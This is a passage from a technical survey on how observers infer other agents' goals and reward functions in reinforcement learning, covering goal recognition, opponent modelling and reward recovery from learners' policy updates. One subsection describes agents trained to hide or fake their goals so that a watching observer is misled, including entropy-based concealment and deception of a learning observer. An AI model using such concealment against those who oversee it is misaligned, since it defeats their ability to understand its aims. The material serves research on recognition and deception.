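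Tisnikar and colleagues also assume that the agent knows the shared goal and the reward function. Their method infers the other agent's competence, whereas SOM assumes competence and infers the goal. In the corridor, agent 1 knew neither agent 2's goal nor its competence. Until agent 2 reached the orange coin, its moves could be explained equally well by a preference for orange or an inability to open the door. Tisnikar and colleagues propose inferring capabilities and preferences together as future work.

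### Learning from other agents instead of oneself

An observer can also learn about other agents from examples instead of using self-simulation. *ToMCAT* (2025) trains a network on the behaviour of many types of teammate, then updates its predictions for a particular teammate from that teammate's recent actions. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to recognise predefined intentions, such as going to pick up an onion, using correct labels from the environment. Neither method needs the observer to share its teammates' abilities or habits, but both need training data that includes agents sufficiently like those the observer will meet. The second also needs someone to define the intentions in advance and label them.

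## Goal recognition with reinforcement-learning policies

Goal recognition uses part of an agent's behaviour to infer which of several goals it is pursuing. The observer ranks a list of candidate goals by how well each explains the sequence of actions it has seen. Self Other-Modeling does this with the observer's own policy. Most goal recognisers instead use a model of how an agent would pursue each goal, and they watch the agent without interacting with it. Their weakness is that these models usually describe an agent that already knows how to reach its goal.

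### From planners to learned policies

A planner is a program that searches for the cheapest sequence of actions leading to a goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, used planners to recognise goals, accepting a goal only if an optimal plan for it fitted the observations. A single wasted step could therefore eliminate the right answer. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced this test with Bayes' rule:

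P(g | O) = P(O | g) · P(g) / Σ P(O | g′) · P(g′)

Here O is the sequence of observations, P(g) is the probability of goal g before seeing them, and the sum covers every goal g′ on the list. To find P(O | g), the planner calculates the minimum cost of a plan for g that includes the observed actions and the minimum cost of one that does not. If c is the first cost minus the second, then P(O | g) = 1/(1 + exp(βc)), where the constant β sets how strongly extra cost lowers the probability.

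This approach needs a hand-written model of the environment, and the planner has to run for every goal while the agent is moving. Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, do the expensive work in advance. Their method, GRAQL, invents a reward function for each candidate goal, worth 100 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. It then runs ordinary Q-learning for 500 episodes to learn Q_g(s, a), the action values for an agent pursuing g. When an agent appears, the observer compares its actions with each Q_g in one of three ways:

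- MaxUtil adds up Q_g(s, a) over the observed states and actions.
- KL-divergence converts Q_g into a policy and measures how far that policy is from the observed actions.
- Divergence Point finds the first action that the policy for g would almost never take.

The observer does not estimate the agent's actual rewards, a step Amado and colleagues consider redundant for recognising a goal. It can therefore infer which goal the agent is pursuing, but not how much the agent would give up to reach it.

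### A grid with two goals

Suppose an agent in an open grid can move up, down, left or right. Goal A is two columns to its left and four rows up, and goal B is two columns to its right and four rows up, so each is six moves away. Every move gives a reward of −1. Q_g(s, a) is then minus the number of moves the agent needs to reach goal g from s if it starts with a and takes a shortest route from there. For goal A, starting with up or left gives −6, while starting with down or right gives −8 because the agent has to undo the move. The formula from LOQA turns these values into probabilities by dividing exp Q for each move by the sum of exp Q over all four moves.

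| First move | Probability if the goal is A | Probability if the goal is B |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Left | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Right | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Down | 0.06 | 0.06 |

If the observer considers both goals equally likely at first and the agent moves up twice, the probability of A stays at 0.5. If the agent then moves left, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 0.44/(0.44 + 0.06) = 0.88, and a second left move raises it to 0.98. Prior knowledge matters most when there is little evidence. If the observer knew that agents in this grid went to B twice as often as to A, the first left move would raise the probability of A only to 0.79.

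Amado and colleagues tested GRAQL in three small planning domains, with ten problems in each and four similar candidate goals per problem. When the observer saw every action of an optimal agent, the KL version was always right. With only 10% of the actions visible, which is about one action per problem, it had F-scores of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.80, compared with 0.39, 0.44 and 0.59 for Ramírez and Geffner's planner. (An F-score combines how many of the goals that a method names are correct with how many of the correct goals it names.)

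The planner did better than its low scores suggest. It included the true goal in its answer at least nine times out of ten, but it often named other goals as well because it could not tell them apart. Naming several goals may be the right answer after a single action. GRAQL more often picked a single goal, and in these domains its choices were usually good.

### Several agents in unknown teams

With several agents, an observer may also need to work out who is cooperating with whom. Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition*, infer the teams and their goals together. In their test environment, four agents form two teams of two, and each team has seven blocks to stack. A goal is an ordered tower of two, three or four blocks, which gives 42 + 210 + 840 = 1,092 possible goals per team. There are three ways to split four agents into pairs and two ways to assign the pairs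 to the two sets of blocks, so the observer has to compare

6 × 1,092 × 1,092 = 7,154,784

hypotheses after every step. Six agents in three such teams would give 90 × 1,092 × 1,092 × 1,092, or about 117 billion.

Training a separate policy for each combination would be hopeless. Thomas and colleagues train one neural network whose inputs include the state, the acting agent, a candidate team and a candidate goal. It also receives the actions that supposed teammates have already chosen in the same step. The observer can then ask how likely an agent's action would be if it belonged to a particular team with a particular goal. The score of a hypothesis h is

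S(h) = Σₜ Σᵢ log π(aⁱₜ | state, agent i's team, that team's goal)

where aⁱₜ is the action of agent i at step t. A small minimum probability keeps one impossible-looking action from sending the score to minus infinity.

Each team's part of the score depends only on its own members and goal, so the observer can score the teams separately and add the results. This requires only 6 × 2 × 1,092 = 13,104 team scores per step, but adding them in every combination would still produce more than seven million totals. Branch-and-bound, a standard search technique, avoids most of these additions.

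Suppose the observer keeps the ten best hypotheses, and the worst of them scores −12. Under another division into teams, the best goal scores −20 for the first team and −3 for the second. No combination of goals under that division can score above −23, so the observer can discard all 1,192,464 of them at once. If a division can't be discarded this way, the observer sorts each team's goals from best to worst and combines them in that order, stopping when no remaining combination can enter the top ten.

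Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so scores never rise as more actions arrive. An upper limit calculated at an earlier step therefore remains valid, and if it is already too low, the observer can skip updating that division's scores. Thomas and colleagues prove that this pruning gives the same ranking as exhaustive search, apart from ties.

In the experiments, the observer built 10 complete hypotheses at the last step instead of 7.15 million. Total running time fell by a factor of only 2.91 at low noise and 2.43 when 20% of steps contained random actions. The neural network still had to calculate about half of the team scores at low noise, and pruning cannot remove these calculations as easily as it removes additions.

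The observer's final answer was correct in all 20 runs, five at each of four noise levels. It identified the teams after an average of 1.6 steps but needed 6.4 to 7.2 steps to identify the goals as well. The runs lasted only 7.0 to 8.4 steps, so the towers were nearly finished by then. The teams were probably easy to identify because each had its own blocks, so an agent revealed its team by touching one. The method also lowers the score of any goal that the team has not achieved by the end, which improves the final accuracy but does not help with prediction.

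Thomas and colleagues call their scoring rule non-competitive because one team's score cannot depend on another team's goal. This independence makes the pruning work, but it is a serious limitation for the games in this report. A team that abandons its tower to block a rival is responding to the rival's goal, and the scoring rule cannot represent that. Thomas and colleagues leave shared resources and larger teams to future work.

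### Inferring intentions without a list of goals

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues' method, MIX, represents an opponent's intention as an embedding instead of choosing from a list of goals. The embedding is a short list of numbers that a neural network computes, and it need not correspond to anything a person could name. The observer is also a player here, and it passes the embedding to its policy along with its own observation.

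Four networks each take the agent's own observations and past actions as input. The first learns to predict the opponents' next actions, the second what the opponents currently see, and the third a future state of the game. The fourth learns to recognise the reward that the agent will collect over the next few steps. A fifth network, the mixer, computes a weighted sum of the four results, with a separate weight for each feature. It trains together with the policy, so it gives more weight to information that raises the agent's return. The agent needs its opponents' actions and observations during training but not when it plays.

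Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues argue that the most useful description of an opponent depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, it helps to know the opponent's next move, while in chess the position several moves later matters more. Their experiments support this. An agent that used only the future-reward network did well in a predator-and-prey game and a food-gathering game but struggled in a three-card version of poker. The network that predicted the opponent's observations, which include its hidden card, did best in poker. MIX matched or beat the best single network in three of the four games and did slightly worse than it in poker.

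MIX earned higher returns than most of the alternatives. It beat all the baselines in the predator-and-prey game and in a football scenario with six built-in opponents, where Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues averaged 20 training runs. In poker, it tied for best with LIAM, an earlier method that predicts the opponent's action and observation. In the food-gathering game, a method that predicts future states matched MIX when opponents were similar to one another, and slightly beat it when they were both similar and new. MIX's advantage was clearest when the opponents were very different from one another. A single network of the same total size, trained on all four predictions at once, did worse than MIX, so the gain does not come only from having more to predict or more parameters.

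An agent can earn higher returns without inferring a goal. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the agent's opponent from the embeddings, and its accuracy was well above chance. The embeddings therefore distinguish opponents, but two opponents with different goals could still receive the same embedding if they affect the agent in the same way. The future-reward network in particular learns how an opponent's behaviour affects agent 1's reward, whereas shaping requires information about how agent 1's behaviour affects agent 2's reward.

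The opponents also keep their policies fixed. Some tests use unfamiliar opponents, but the authors leave opponents that learn during the encounter to future work.

### When the list of goals changes

GRAQL has to train a new value function for each goal added to the set of candidates. *ODGR* (Shamir, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed online dynamic goal recognition, in which new sets of candidate goals arrive over time. The observer first learns about the environment, then adapts to the current set of goals, and finally identifies the goal behind each sequence of actions. When a new set arrives, the observer can return to the second stage without repeating the first.

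"Dynamic" here refers to the list. The agent has only one goal within a sequence, so the problem does not cover an agent that starts toward A and then switches to another goal.

*Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of adapting to new goals. One is to train a single policy that takes the goal as an input, in the hope that it generalises to new ones. Another, GRAML, trains a network on pairs of action sequences to place two sequences close together if they lead to the same goal. To add a goal, the observer needs only some examples of agents reaching it, and one version of GRAML generates these itself.

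In a maze with four rooms, GRAML's two versions identified the goal with 68% and 75% accuracy from the first 30% of a run, and 97% and 96% from a complete run. DRACO, which trains a separate policy for every goal, reached 56% from the first 30% and 87% from a complete run. But DRACO was much better in a maze with a central obstacle and generally better in a parking task, so GRAML's quick adaptation came with lower accuracy there.

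Two methods that used the single general policy were 22% accurate in the four-room maze, whether they saw 30% of the run or all of it. The problems had between three and nine candidate goals, so 22% is about what guessing would achieve. Because seeing more of the run didn't improve their accuracy, the methods were probably not using the extra evidence, perhaps because the general policy behaved almost identically for every goal in that maze. The same methods reached 98% accuracy on a robot-arm task.

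### When the agent is still learning

In the same grid, suppose that agent 2 wants goal B but is only half trained. It has reached B once, by a route that began with two moves to the left, and has learned to repeat that ten-move route instead of taking a six-move one: left twice, up twice, right four times, then up twice. The table shows the probability that two observers assign to goal A. The first assumes that the agent follows the competent policies from the earlier table. The second assumes that it follows them half the time and moves at random otherwise.

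| Latest moves | Probability of A, assuming a competent agent | Probability of A, allowing for random moves |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Up, up | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Right, right | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Right, right | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Up, up | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The first observer is almost certain of the wrong goal, A, and still favours it after six of the ten moves. The second observer allows for random mistakes and is therefore less confident, but it also favours A at that point and is slower to accept B afterwards. Treating Agent 2's detour as noise does not remove the error, because the detour is a habit.

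In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina found that methods based on planning costs gave counter-intuitive results even for slightly suboptimal agents. They propose measuring how far an agent is likely to depart from optimal behaviour. An observer could use this measure to decide how much to trust its ranking of possible goals, but would still need other evidence to find the right one.

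Amado and colleagues tested a milder kind of incompetence. They inserted two wasted moves into an otherwise optimal plan, so the agent needed two more moves to recover. With half of the actions visible, MaxUtil had F-scores of 0.90 and 0.95 in two domains. In the third, a grid much like the one here, it scored 0.50, while Ramírez and Geffner's planner scored 0.75. GRAQL's value functions came from short training runs, but the agents it observed were competent apart from the inserted moves. The experiment therefore shows that a half-trained observer can recognise a skilled agent, but not whether a skilled observer can recognise a half-trained one.

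An observer can recognize an agent's goal more accurately if it has seen how that agent behaves. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) learns a policy for each goal by imitating recorded examples of agents pursuing it, including their mistakes and habits. In one grid experiment, the agent always took the same shortest route to each goal, going north then east to one and east then south to the other. GRAIL identified the goal perfectly from the first 20% of the route, while GRAQL, which had no basis for favoring one shortest route over another, had F-scores of about 0.3 to 0.5.

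GRAIL was also more accurate than GRAQL when agents turned unnecessarily before every action. With six candidate goals and 30% of the actions visible, its best version had an F-score of 0.84, compared with 0.57 for GRAQL. GRAQL assumes that agents are competent, which helped it do slightly better than GRAIL when the agents behaved optimally and there were only two or four goals.

GRAIL needs examples that are labelled with the correct goal and show how the agent behaves now. In the grid, GRAIL would learn from agent 2's earlier runs that a move to the left can mean B. Those examples are out of date once agent 2 learns the direct route. If agent 2 later moves left to reach A, GRAIL may still infer B because its examples include the old detour. GRAML has a similar difficulty, since its developers can add clumsy behaviour to the training data but have to know which kind to add.

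None of these methods models how the agent's policy will change from one episode to the next, which could help identify its goal. If, over several updates, agent 2 detours less far to the left and returns to the right earlier, that trend points to B even though the first moves of each episode still point to A.

### When the agent hides its goal

The ten moves in the table could also come from a skilled agent that wants B and is pretending to want A. *What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered) lists the assumptions that goal recognisers make about the agent they observe, including whether it knows it is being watched and whether it is cooperative or adversarial. A deceptive agent can easily exploit a recogniser that assumes the agent it observes is efficient and does not care about being watched.

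*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (2023) distinguishes simulation, which means displaying a false goal, from dissimulation, which means hiding the true one. It measures dissimulation by the entropy of the observer's beliefs:

dissimulation = −Σ P(g | O) · log₂ P(g | O)

With two goals, the entropy is 1 bit when the observer considers them equally likely and 0 when it is certain. In the grid, an agent that wants B can move up four times and then right twice. Each upward move is equally likely under both goals, so the entropy stays at 1 bit until the fifth of six moves. The agent conceals its goal for most of the journey and still takes a shortest route. Pretending to want A by making the detour takes four extra moves, but it gives the observer a false belief instead of leaving it undecided.

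*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) presents two ways to train an agent to hide its goal. The agent either chooses actions that maximise this entropy or mixes honest behaviour with deliberately irrational behaviour. A recognition program and human participants then had to estimate where the agents were going. A survey, *AI Deception* (2025), describes this kind of training as the dual of inverse reinforcement learning, since the agent's behaviour is designed to defeat the inference.

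An observer could add deceptive policies to its list of hypotheses. Suppose an agent hiding its goal would move up with probability 0.9 at each of its first four steps, whichever goal it had. Four upward moves then have a probability of 0.66 if the agent is hiding its goal and 0.04 if it is honest, so the observer has good reason to suspect concealment. It still cannot tell whether the goal is A or B. It might also be wrong to suspect concealment, because an honest agent with a habit of going up first would make the same moves.

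Repeated encounters could help the observer, since it may eventually see where the agent ends up and learn from its own mistakes, but the agent can adapt too. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study deception against an observer that learns. The agent's path in one encounter affects what the observer believes in later ones, so the agent has a reason to shape the observer's learning.

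## Recovering a reward function from a sequence of policy updates

Goal recognisers can misread an agent that is still learning, because they compare its behaviour with that of an agent that has finished learning. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) use the changes in an agent's behaviour as it learns as evidence of its goal. In their example, Alice learns a Japanese board game by playing against her grandfather while Bob watches. Bob speaks no Japanese, so nobody can explain the game to him. He wants to infer enough to beat them both, using only how Alice's play changes as she improves.

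An observer sees a learner move through policies π₁, π₂, π₃, … and looks for a single reward function that explains every change, assuming a rule by which the learner updates its policy. (Subscripts number one agent's policies in time, and superscripts label agents.) LOLA uses such a rule to predict a learning step from a known reward function, whereas here the observer uses it to infer the reward function from the learning steps. In *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration*, Li and Burdick (2017) describe an observer that revises its estimate after every action it sees, but only the observer is learning, because it assumes that the agent already knows the best action values.

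### What a learner's mistakes reveal

An observer can infer little about a learner's goals from a bad move alone. If the learner later stops making that move, the change is evidence that the move turned out badly by the learner's own standards.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that likes either apples or bananas. Action A usually yields an apple and action B a banana, but with probability ε each yields the other fruit. The agent starts with no opinion about the actions, so its first choice reveals nothing about its preference. If it chooses A, gets a banana and then switches to B, it probably prefers apples. At ε = 0.5 both actions are equally likely to yield either fruit, so a competent agent has no reason to favour one, and its choices don't reveal its preference. A learning agent's choices still do,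 because it reacts to the fruit it happens to get.

Watching an agent learn can remove some of the usual ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. Giles and Chan built an environment with four possible reward functions that all lead to the same finished policy. An observer that watched a finished agent for 500 runs learned nothing about which of the four it had. When the observer watched a learner that chose fairly consistently, the probability it gave to the true reward function approached 1. This learner's estimates start at zero and move towards the rewards it receives, so if every action in a state has a high reward, the first one it tries looks better than the untried ones. The high reward shared by all the actions would make no difference to an agent that knew all the values.

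Learners sometimes reveal less about their reward function than agents that have finished learning. On a five-by-five grid, learners could reveal more when both kinds of agent chose actions quite randomly, but finished agents revealed more when both chose consistently. In small random environments, each run by a learner carried less information than a run by a finished agent, but the learner's whole series of runs carried more. The finished agent keeps repeating the same near-optimal behaviour, while the learner's changes give information about many different courses of action.

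### Inverting a soft improvement

Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner gets a bonus for keeping its choices random. Its objective is its return plus α times the entropy of its policy, summed over the run with the usual discounting. Let Q₁(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then following the old policy π₁, including the bonus. A soft policy improvement replaces π₁ with

π₂(a | s) = exp(Q₁(s, a)/α) / Z(s)

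where Z(s) makes the probabilities in state s add up to one. Taking logarithms and multiplying by α gives

α · ln π₂(a | s) = Q₁(s, a) − α · ln Z(s)

An observer that knows π₂ and α therefore knows all the action values except for one number in each state. Subtracting such a number from every action in a state has the same effect as adding a shaping term to the reward, like the kitchen bonus in the earlier example. The left-hand side is thus the action value for a shaped version of the learner's reward, r̄. An action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so subtracting the second part leaves the first:

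r̄(s, a) = α · ln π₂(a | s) + αγ · (average over next states s′ of KL(s′))

KL(s′) = Σ π₁(a′ | s′) · ln [π₁(a′ | s′) / π₂(a′ | s′)]

The last quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the learner's policy changed in state s′. It is large where the old policy needed a lot of correction. If the learner becomes more likely to choose an action that leads to such a state, it can't be expecting much from its old behaviour there, so the formula assigns more reward to the action itself.

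When each run lasts only one move, the second term drops out. If α = 0.3 and the learner goes from choosing two actions equally often to choosing the first 90% of the time and the second 10%, the first action's reward is 0.3 × ln 9 ≈ 0.66 higher than the second's.

Jacq and colleagues prove that the recovered reward has the same best policy as the true one. They also prove that shaping terms leave every soft improvement unchanged, so observing more improvements can't remove the remaining ambiguity. The finished policy leaves the same ambiguity, so an observer who knows the exact policies before and after a soft improvement can infer the reward earlier, but no more completely. Knowing that the reward depends only on the state reduces the ambiguity, and in a deterministic environment only an unknown constant remains.

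In a small grid world, Jacq and colleagues gave the observer the learner's exact policies before and after one step of soft policy improvement. The learner started from random play, and the step raised its score from −19.7 to 0.72. An agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the highest possible, although the observer had never seen good play.

In practice, observers see actions and have to estimate the policies from them. Jacq and colleagues fit one policy to each batch of behaviour, then search for a single reward function that explains all the policy improvements, with a separate shaping term for each improvement. In larger environments, this search tended to find rewards that failed in unfamiliar states. They avoided this by starting the search from a reward that would make the learner's last observed behaviour optimal.

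### Fitting reward weights to gradient steps

Many learners do not improve at every update. LOGEL, the method that Ramponi and colleagues propose, assumes only that the learner follows the gradient of its return, even if a step happens to make it worse. In exchange, it needs to know what the reward could depend on. With two known features φ₁ and φ₂, the reward is

R(s, a) = ω₁ · φ₁(s, a) + ω₂ · φ₂(s, a)

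and the observer looks for the weights ω₁ and ω₂. Let ψ₁(θ) and ψ₂(θ) be the expected discounted totals of the features when the learner plays with parameters θ. Its return is ω₁ψ₁ + ω₂ψ₂, so with learning rate ηₜ its step at update t is

Δₜ = ηₜ · (ω₁ · ∂ψ₁/∂θ + ω₂ · ∂ψ₂/∂θ)

The observer can estimate these derivatives without knowing the reward, since they depend only on the features, the policy and the environment. Every step then gives one linear equation per policy parameter, with the weights as the only unknowns. Write Gₜ for the matrix of derivatives, with a row for each parameter and a column for each feature. The weights that minimise the total squared error Σₜ ‖Δₜ − ηₜGₜω‖² are

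ω̂ = (Σₜ ηₜ · ηₜ · GₜᵀGₜ)⁻¹ · (Σₜ ηₜ · GₜᵀΔₜ)

where ᵀ exchanges a matrix's rows and columns.

Suppose a driver's policy is a single number θ, its speed. The features are progress, ψ₁ = θ, and risk, ψ₂ = ½θ², and their derivatives are 1 and θ. The true weights are 3 and −1, so the gradient is 3 − θ and the best speed is 3. The driver starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5. It estimates its gradient from experience, and sampling error makes its second step 0.80 instead of 0.75.

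| Update | θ before | Derivative of progress | Derivative of risk | Step | Step divided by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.50 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

No pair of weights fits all three steps exactly. The least-squares formula reduces to two equations:

3ω₁ + 3.8ω₂ = 5.3

3.8ω₁ + 7.54ω₂ = 4.01

The solution is ω₁ ≈ 3.02 and ω₂ ≈ −0.99, close to the true weights. Using only the last two updates would give less accurate estimates, 3.29 and −1.13, because the driver's speeds at those updates are too similar for the observer to separate the two weights well. An expert driver, already at θ = 3, would provide only the equation ω₁ + 3ω₂ = 0, which fixes the ratio of the weights but also allows both to be zero.

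The formula has a unique solution only if every combination of the features affects the learner's gradient at some update. A combination that amounts to a shaping term never affects the gradient, so LOGEL avoids the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning only if the features cannot be combined into such a term. When the solution is nearly undetermined, Ramponi and colleagues add a penalty on large weights.

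If the observer doesn't know the learning rates, LOGEL alternates between fitting the rates and fitting the weights. This would fail if the driver's learning rate could change at every update, because the observer could then choose rates that match the step sizes for any weights that make the gradient positive. A policy with many parameters is more informative because each step also has a direction.

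Ramponi and colleagues gave the observer the true policy parameters in a grid with five regions, each with its own reward weight. The observer could recover the weights from a single update when it had plenty of sample runs to estimate the derivatives, but it needed several updates when it had only five runs of 20 steps per policy. Part of their error bound does not shrink with more updates, because errors in the estimated derivatives bias the fit, but this bias did not visibly worsen the results in the experiment.

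Ramponi and colleagues also report a preliminary test in a traffic simulator, where a car learned to enter a main road. The true weights, scaled to add up to 1, were 0.9980 for crashes, 0.0017 for time and 0.0003 for jerky acceleration. After ten updates, LOGEL recovered 0.9424, 0.0401 and 0.0174. The researchers call the two sets of weights "quite similar", and the order of importance is right, but the ratios are much less accurate. A crash is as bad as almost 590 extra time steps under the true weights, but fewer than 24 under the recovered ones. A car trained on the recovered reward might take risks that the original driver would not.

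### When each policy lasts for only a few moves

An observer needs enough data from a policy to fit it. Jacq and colleagues gave their observer at least 1,000 state-action pairs per policy, but a learner that updates after every short episode produces far fewer. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) pool consecutive episodes, a technique they call bundle behavior cloning. If the learning rate is small, neighbouring policies are almost the same, so the observer can fit one policy to a whole bundle. The observer then uses the differences between successive fitted policies as estimates of the learner's updates. A neural network learns a reward for each state that would explain those updates, so nobody has to choose the features.

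The observer must know the learning rate and that the learner uses REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. It must also see every state and action. Larger bundles provide more data but mix more distinct policies. Sivakumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average squared error in the fitted policy is at most

4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2(B − 1)(B − 1) × ε × ε

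B is the number of episodes in a bundle, T is the length of an episode, ε is the most the policy can change between episodes, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and δ sets the probability that the bound fails. As B grows, the middle term shrinks and the other two increase.

The bound is more useful for understanding this trade-off than for estimating the actual error. In the experiments, γ was 0.999 and B was 15, which makes the first term about 56,000ε. The error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if the policy changes by less than about 0.00002 per episode. The proof also assumes that the policies in a bundle are independent, but successive policies of one learner are not.

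The test environment was a seven-by-seven grid with a reward of 20 at the goal and penalties of 2 to 5 elsewhere. The learner trained for 5,000 episodes of 15 steps, giving 333 bundles of 225 state-action pairs. A new policy trained on the recovered reward averaged 57.8, and one trained on the true reward averaged 57.5. The observer could recover the rough shape of the reward function from only the first 50 bundles. Its estimates varied most in squares the learner had rarely visited, so the learner's exploration limits what the observer can infer.

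Because different weights can produce the same policy, as in LOLA's opponent modelling, Sivakumar and colleagues used only the last layer of each fitted network. The observer didn't need to know the exact size of the learner's network, which had 16 hidden units. Networks with 8 or 24 hidden units worked just as well, but one with 32 lowered the average to 46.9. The experiments compare the result with training on the true reward and not with LOGEL. (Sivakumar and colleagues say that Ramponi's experiments assumed known policy parameters, but only the first grid experiment did.)

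### When the observer assumes the wrong learning rule

The driver example shows how assuming the wrong update rule can distort the inferred reward. Suppose the driver halves its learning rate after the first update, from 0.5 to 0.25, and the observer doesn't know this. The first step is still 1.5, but the second is 0.25 × (3 − 1.5) = 0.375. The observer divides it by 0.5, gets a gradient of 0.75, and solves 3 + 1.5ω₂ = 0.75. It concludes that ω₂ is −1.5 instead of −1, mistaking the lower learning rate for a stronger aversion to risk, so it thinks the driver's preferred speed is 2 when it is actually 3.

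Other errors do less harm. Jacq and colleagues' formula multiplies the whole recovered reward by α, so a wrong α changes only the reward's scale. If the observer in the one-move example assumed that α was 0.7 when it was really 0.3, it would infer a reward difference of 1.54 between the actions instead of 0.66, and would still rank them correctly. An agent trained on this reward with the true α would choose the better action too often, with odds of about 168 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

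Jacq and colleagues tested both kinds of error in their grid. The observer always assumed soft policy improvement with α = 0.7. The learner used four algorithms, with a true α of 0.3 if the algorithm had one. The best possible score was again 5.68, and the results are averages over ten runs.

| How the learner improved | Improvements observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
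| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps from uniform play towards the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than the learner in three cases. In the fourth, Q-learning, the difference was well within the variation between runs. The method seems to work fairly well for any learner that shifts steadily towards better actions. But the observer can score highly without finding the right reward, since many wrong rewards also lead to good behaviour in the same grid.

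Ramponi and colleagues found a clearer failure in their five-region grid. Jacq's method did not recover the weights of a policy-gradient learner, and it needed more updates than LOGEL to recover those of Q-learning and soft value iteration. LOGEL recovered the weights of all four learners they tried, although only one followed the policy gradient. The conditions favoured LOGEL, because its features were the five regions themselves, so the true reward was certain to be among its candidates.

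Both methods were also tested on learners trained with PPO on simulated robots. Jacq and colleagues scaled the scores so that the learner's first observed policy scored 0 and its last scored 1. Agents trained on the recovered rewards scored 1.54 on a reaching arm, 1.40 on a running robot and 1.53 on a four-legged one. On a hopping robot they scored −0.99, worse than the learner's first observed policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the method assigned reward to falling over because the robot often fell early in training. The scores above 1 are less surprising because the learner had stopped early, and the new agents started from a copy of its last policy and kept training. Those scores still show that training on the recovered rewards improved on that policy for three of the four robots.

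LOGEL found a good reward for the hopping robot, but Ramponi and colleagues had given it only two features, the distance moved and the size of the action, so they had already picked out much of what matters in the task. Jacq's method had to find the reward with a general neural network.

The worst mistake is to ignore the learning altogether. Giles and Chan's observer had to choose among 25 reward functions in a grid. When it modeled a Q-learner as an agent with a fixed policy, the probability it gave to the true reward was barely above the 4% expected from a random guess, even after 181 runs. In another test, the observer modeled the agent as learning but used the wrong value for λ, a setting that determines how far the learner looks ahead when it updates its estimates. With a true λ of 0.5, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8.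 An observer with a short list of candidates can therefore use a model of learning that is only roughly correct. All of these agents were simulated, and Giles and Chan leave open whether people learn in a similar way.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer if it assumes only that the agent is a no-regret learner, meaning that the agent's average payoff eventually becomes no worse than that of its best fixed action in hindsight. The observer can learn to predict the agent's best action by guessing the action the agent took last, but in general it cannot learn anything else. For instance, if the agent always takes the first action, that action may be the only one with any reward, or all the actions may be equally good.

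Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result for a learner that takes better actions more often and estimates the actions' values more accurately over time, with its errors eventually vanishing. The observer counts how often the learner takes each action and converts the frequencies into rewards with a logarithm, as in the one-move example. If the learner's errors shrink fast enough, the observer's average error also tends to zero, up to a constant that the observer has to fix in advance. The guarantee weakens if the learner takes some action very rarely. This method ignores the order of the actions, so it doesn't use the learner's improvement as evidence and instead needs enough later actions to outweigh the early mistakes.

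### Several learners in one game

In all of these reward-recovery experiments, only one agent learns. With two learners, the feature totals depend on both policies, and so does agent 2's learning step:

Δθ² = η · (ω₁ · ∂ψ₁(θ¹, θ²)/∂θ² + ω₂ · ∂ψ₂(θ¹, θ²)/∂θ²)

The observer can still solve for the weights, but it has to know θ¹ at every update.

Suppose the driver from the earlier example is agent 2 and shares the road with agent 1. Agent 2's risk now rises with both speeds, and the derivative of risk is θ² + θ¹. Agent 1 is stationary during the first update, and agent 2's speed rises from 0 to 1.5 as before. Then agent 1 speeds up to θ¹ = 1. Agent 2's gradient falls to 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and it takes a step of 0.25. An observer that knows about agent 1 solves 3 + 2.5ω₂ = 0.5 and gets the correct weight, −1. An observer that ignores agent 1 solves 3 + 1.5ω₂ = 0.5 and gets −1.67, so it mistakes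 agent 2's response to agent 1 for a stronger dislike of risk.

The soft-improvement method has the same difficulty, because next-state probabilities depend on agent 1's policy. Its assumption of steady improvement is also less likely to hold in a game, since agent 2 may update sensibly and still end up with a lower return because agent 1 has changed too.

A bystander therefore has to estimate every agent's policy at every update. An agent taking part at least knows its own, and it can vary its behaviour to make the others' steps more informative. (Choosing one's actions in order to recover payoffs is a separate line of work with no-regret learners.)

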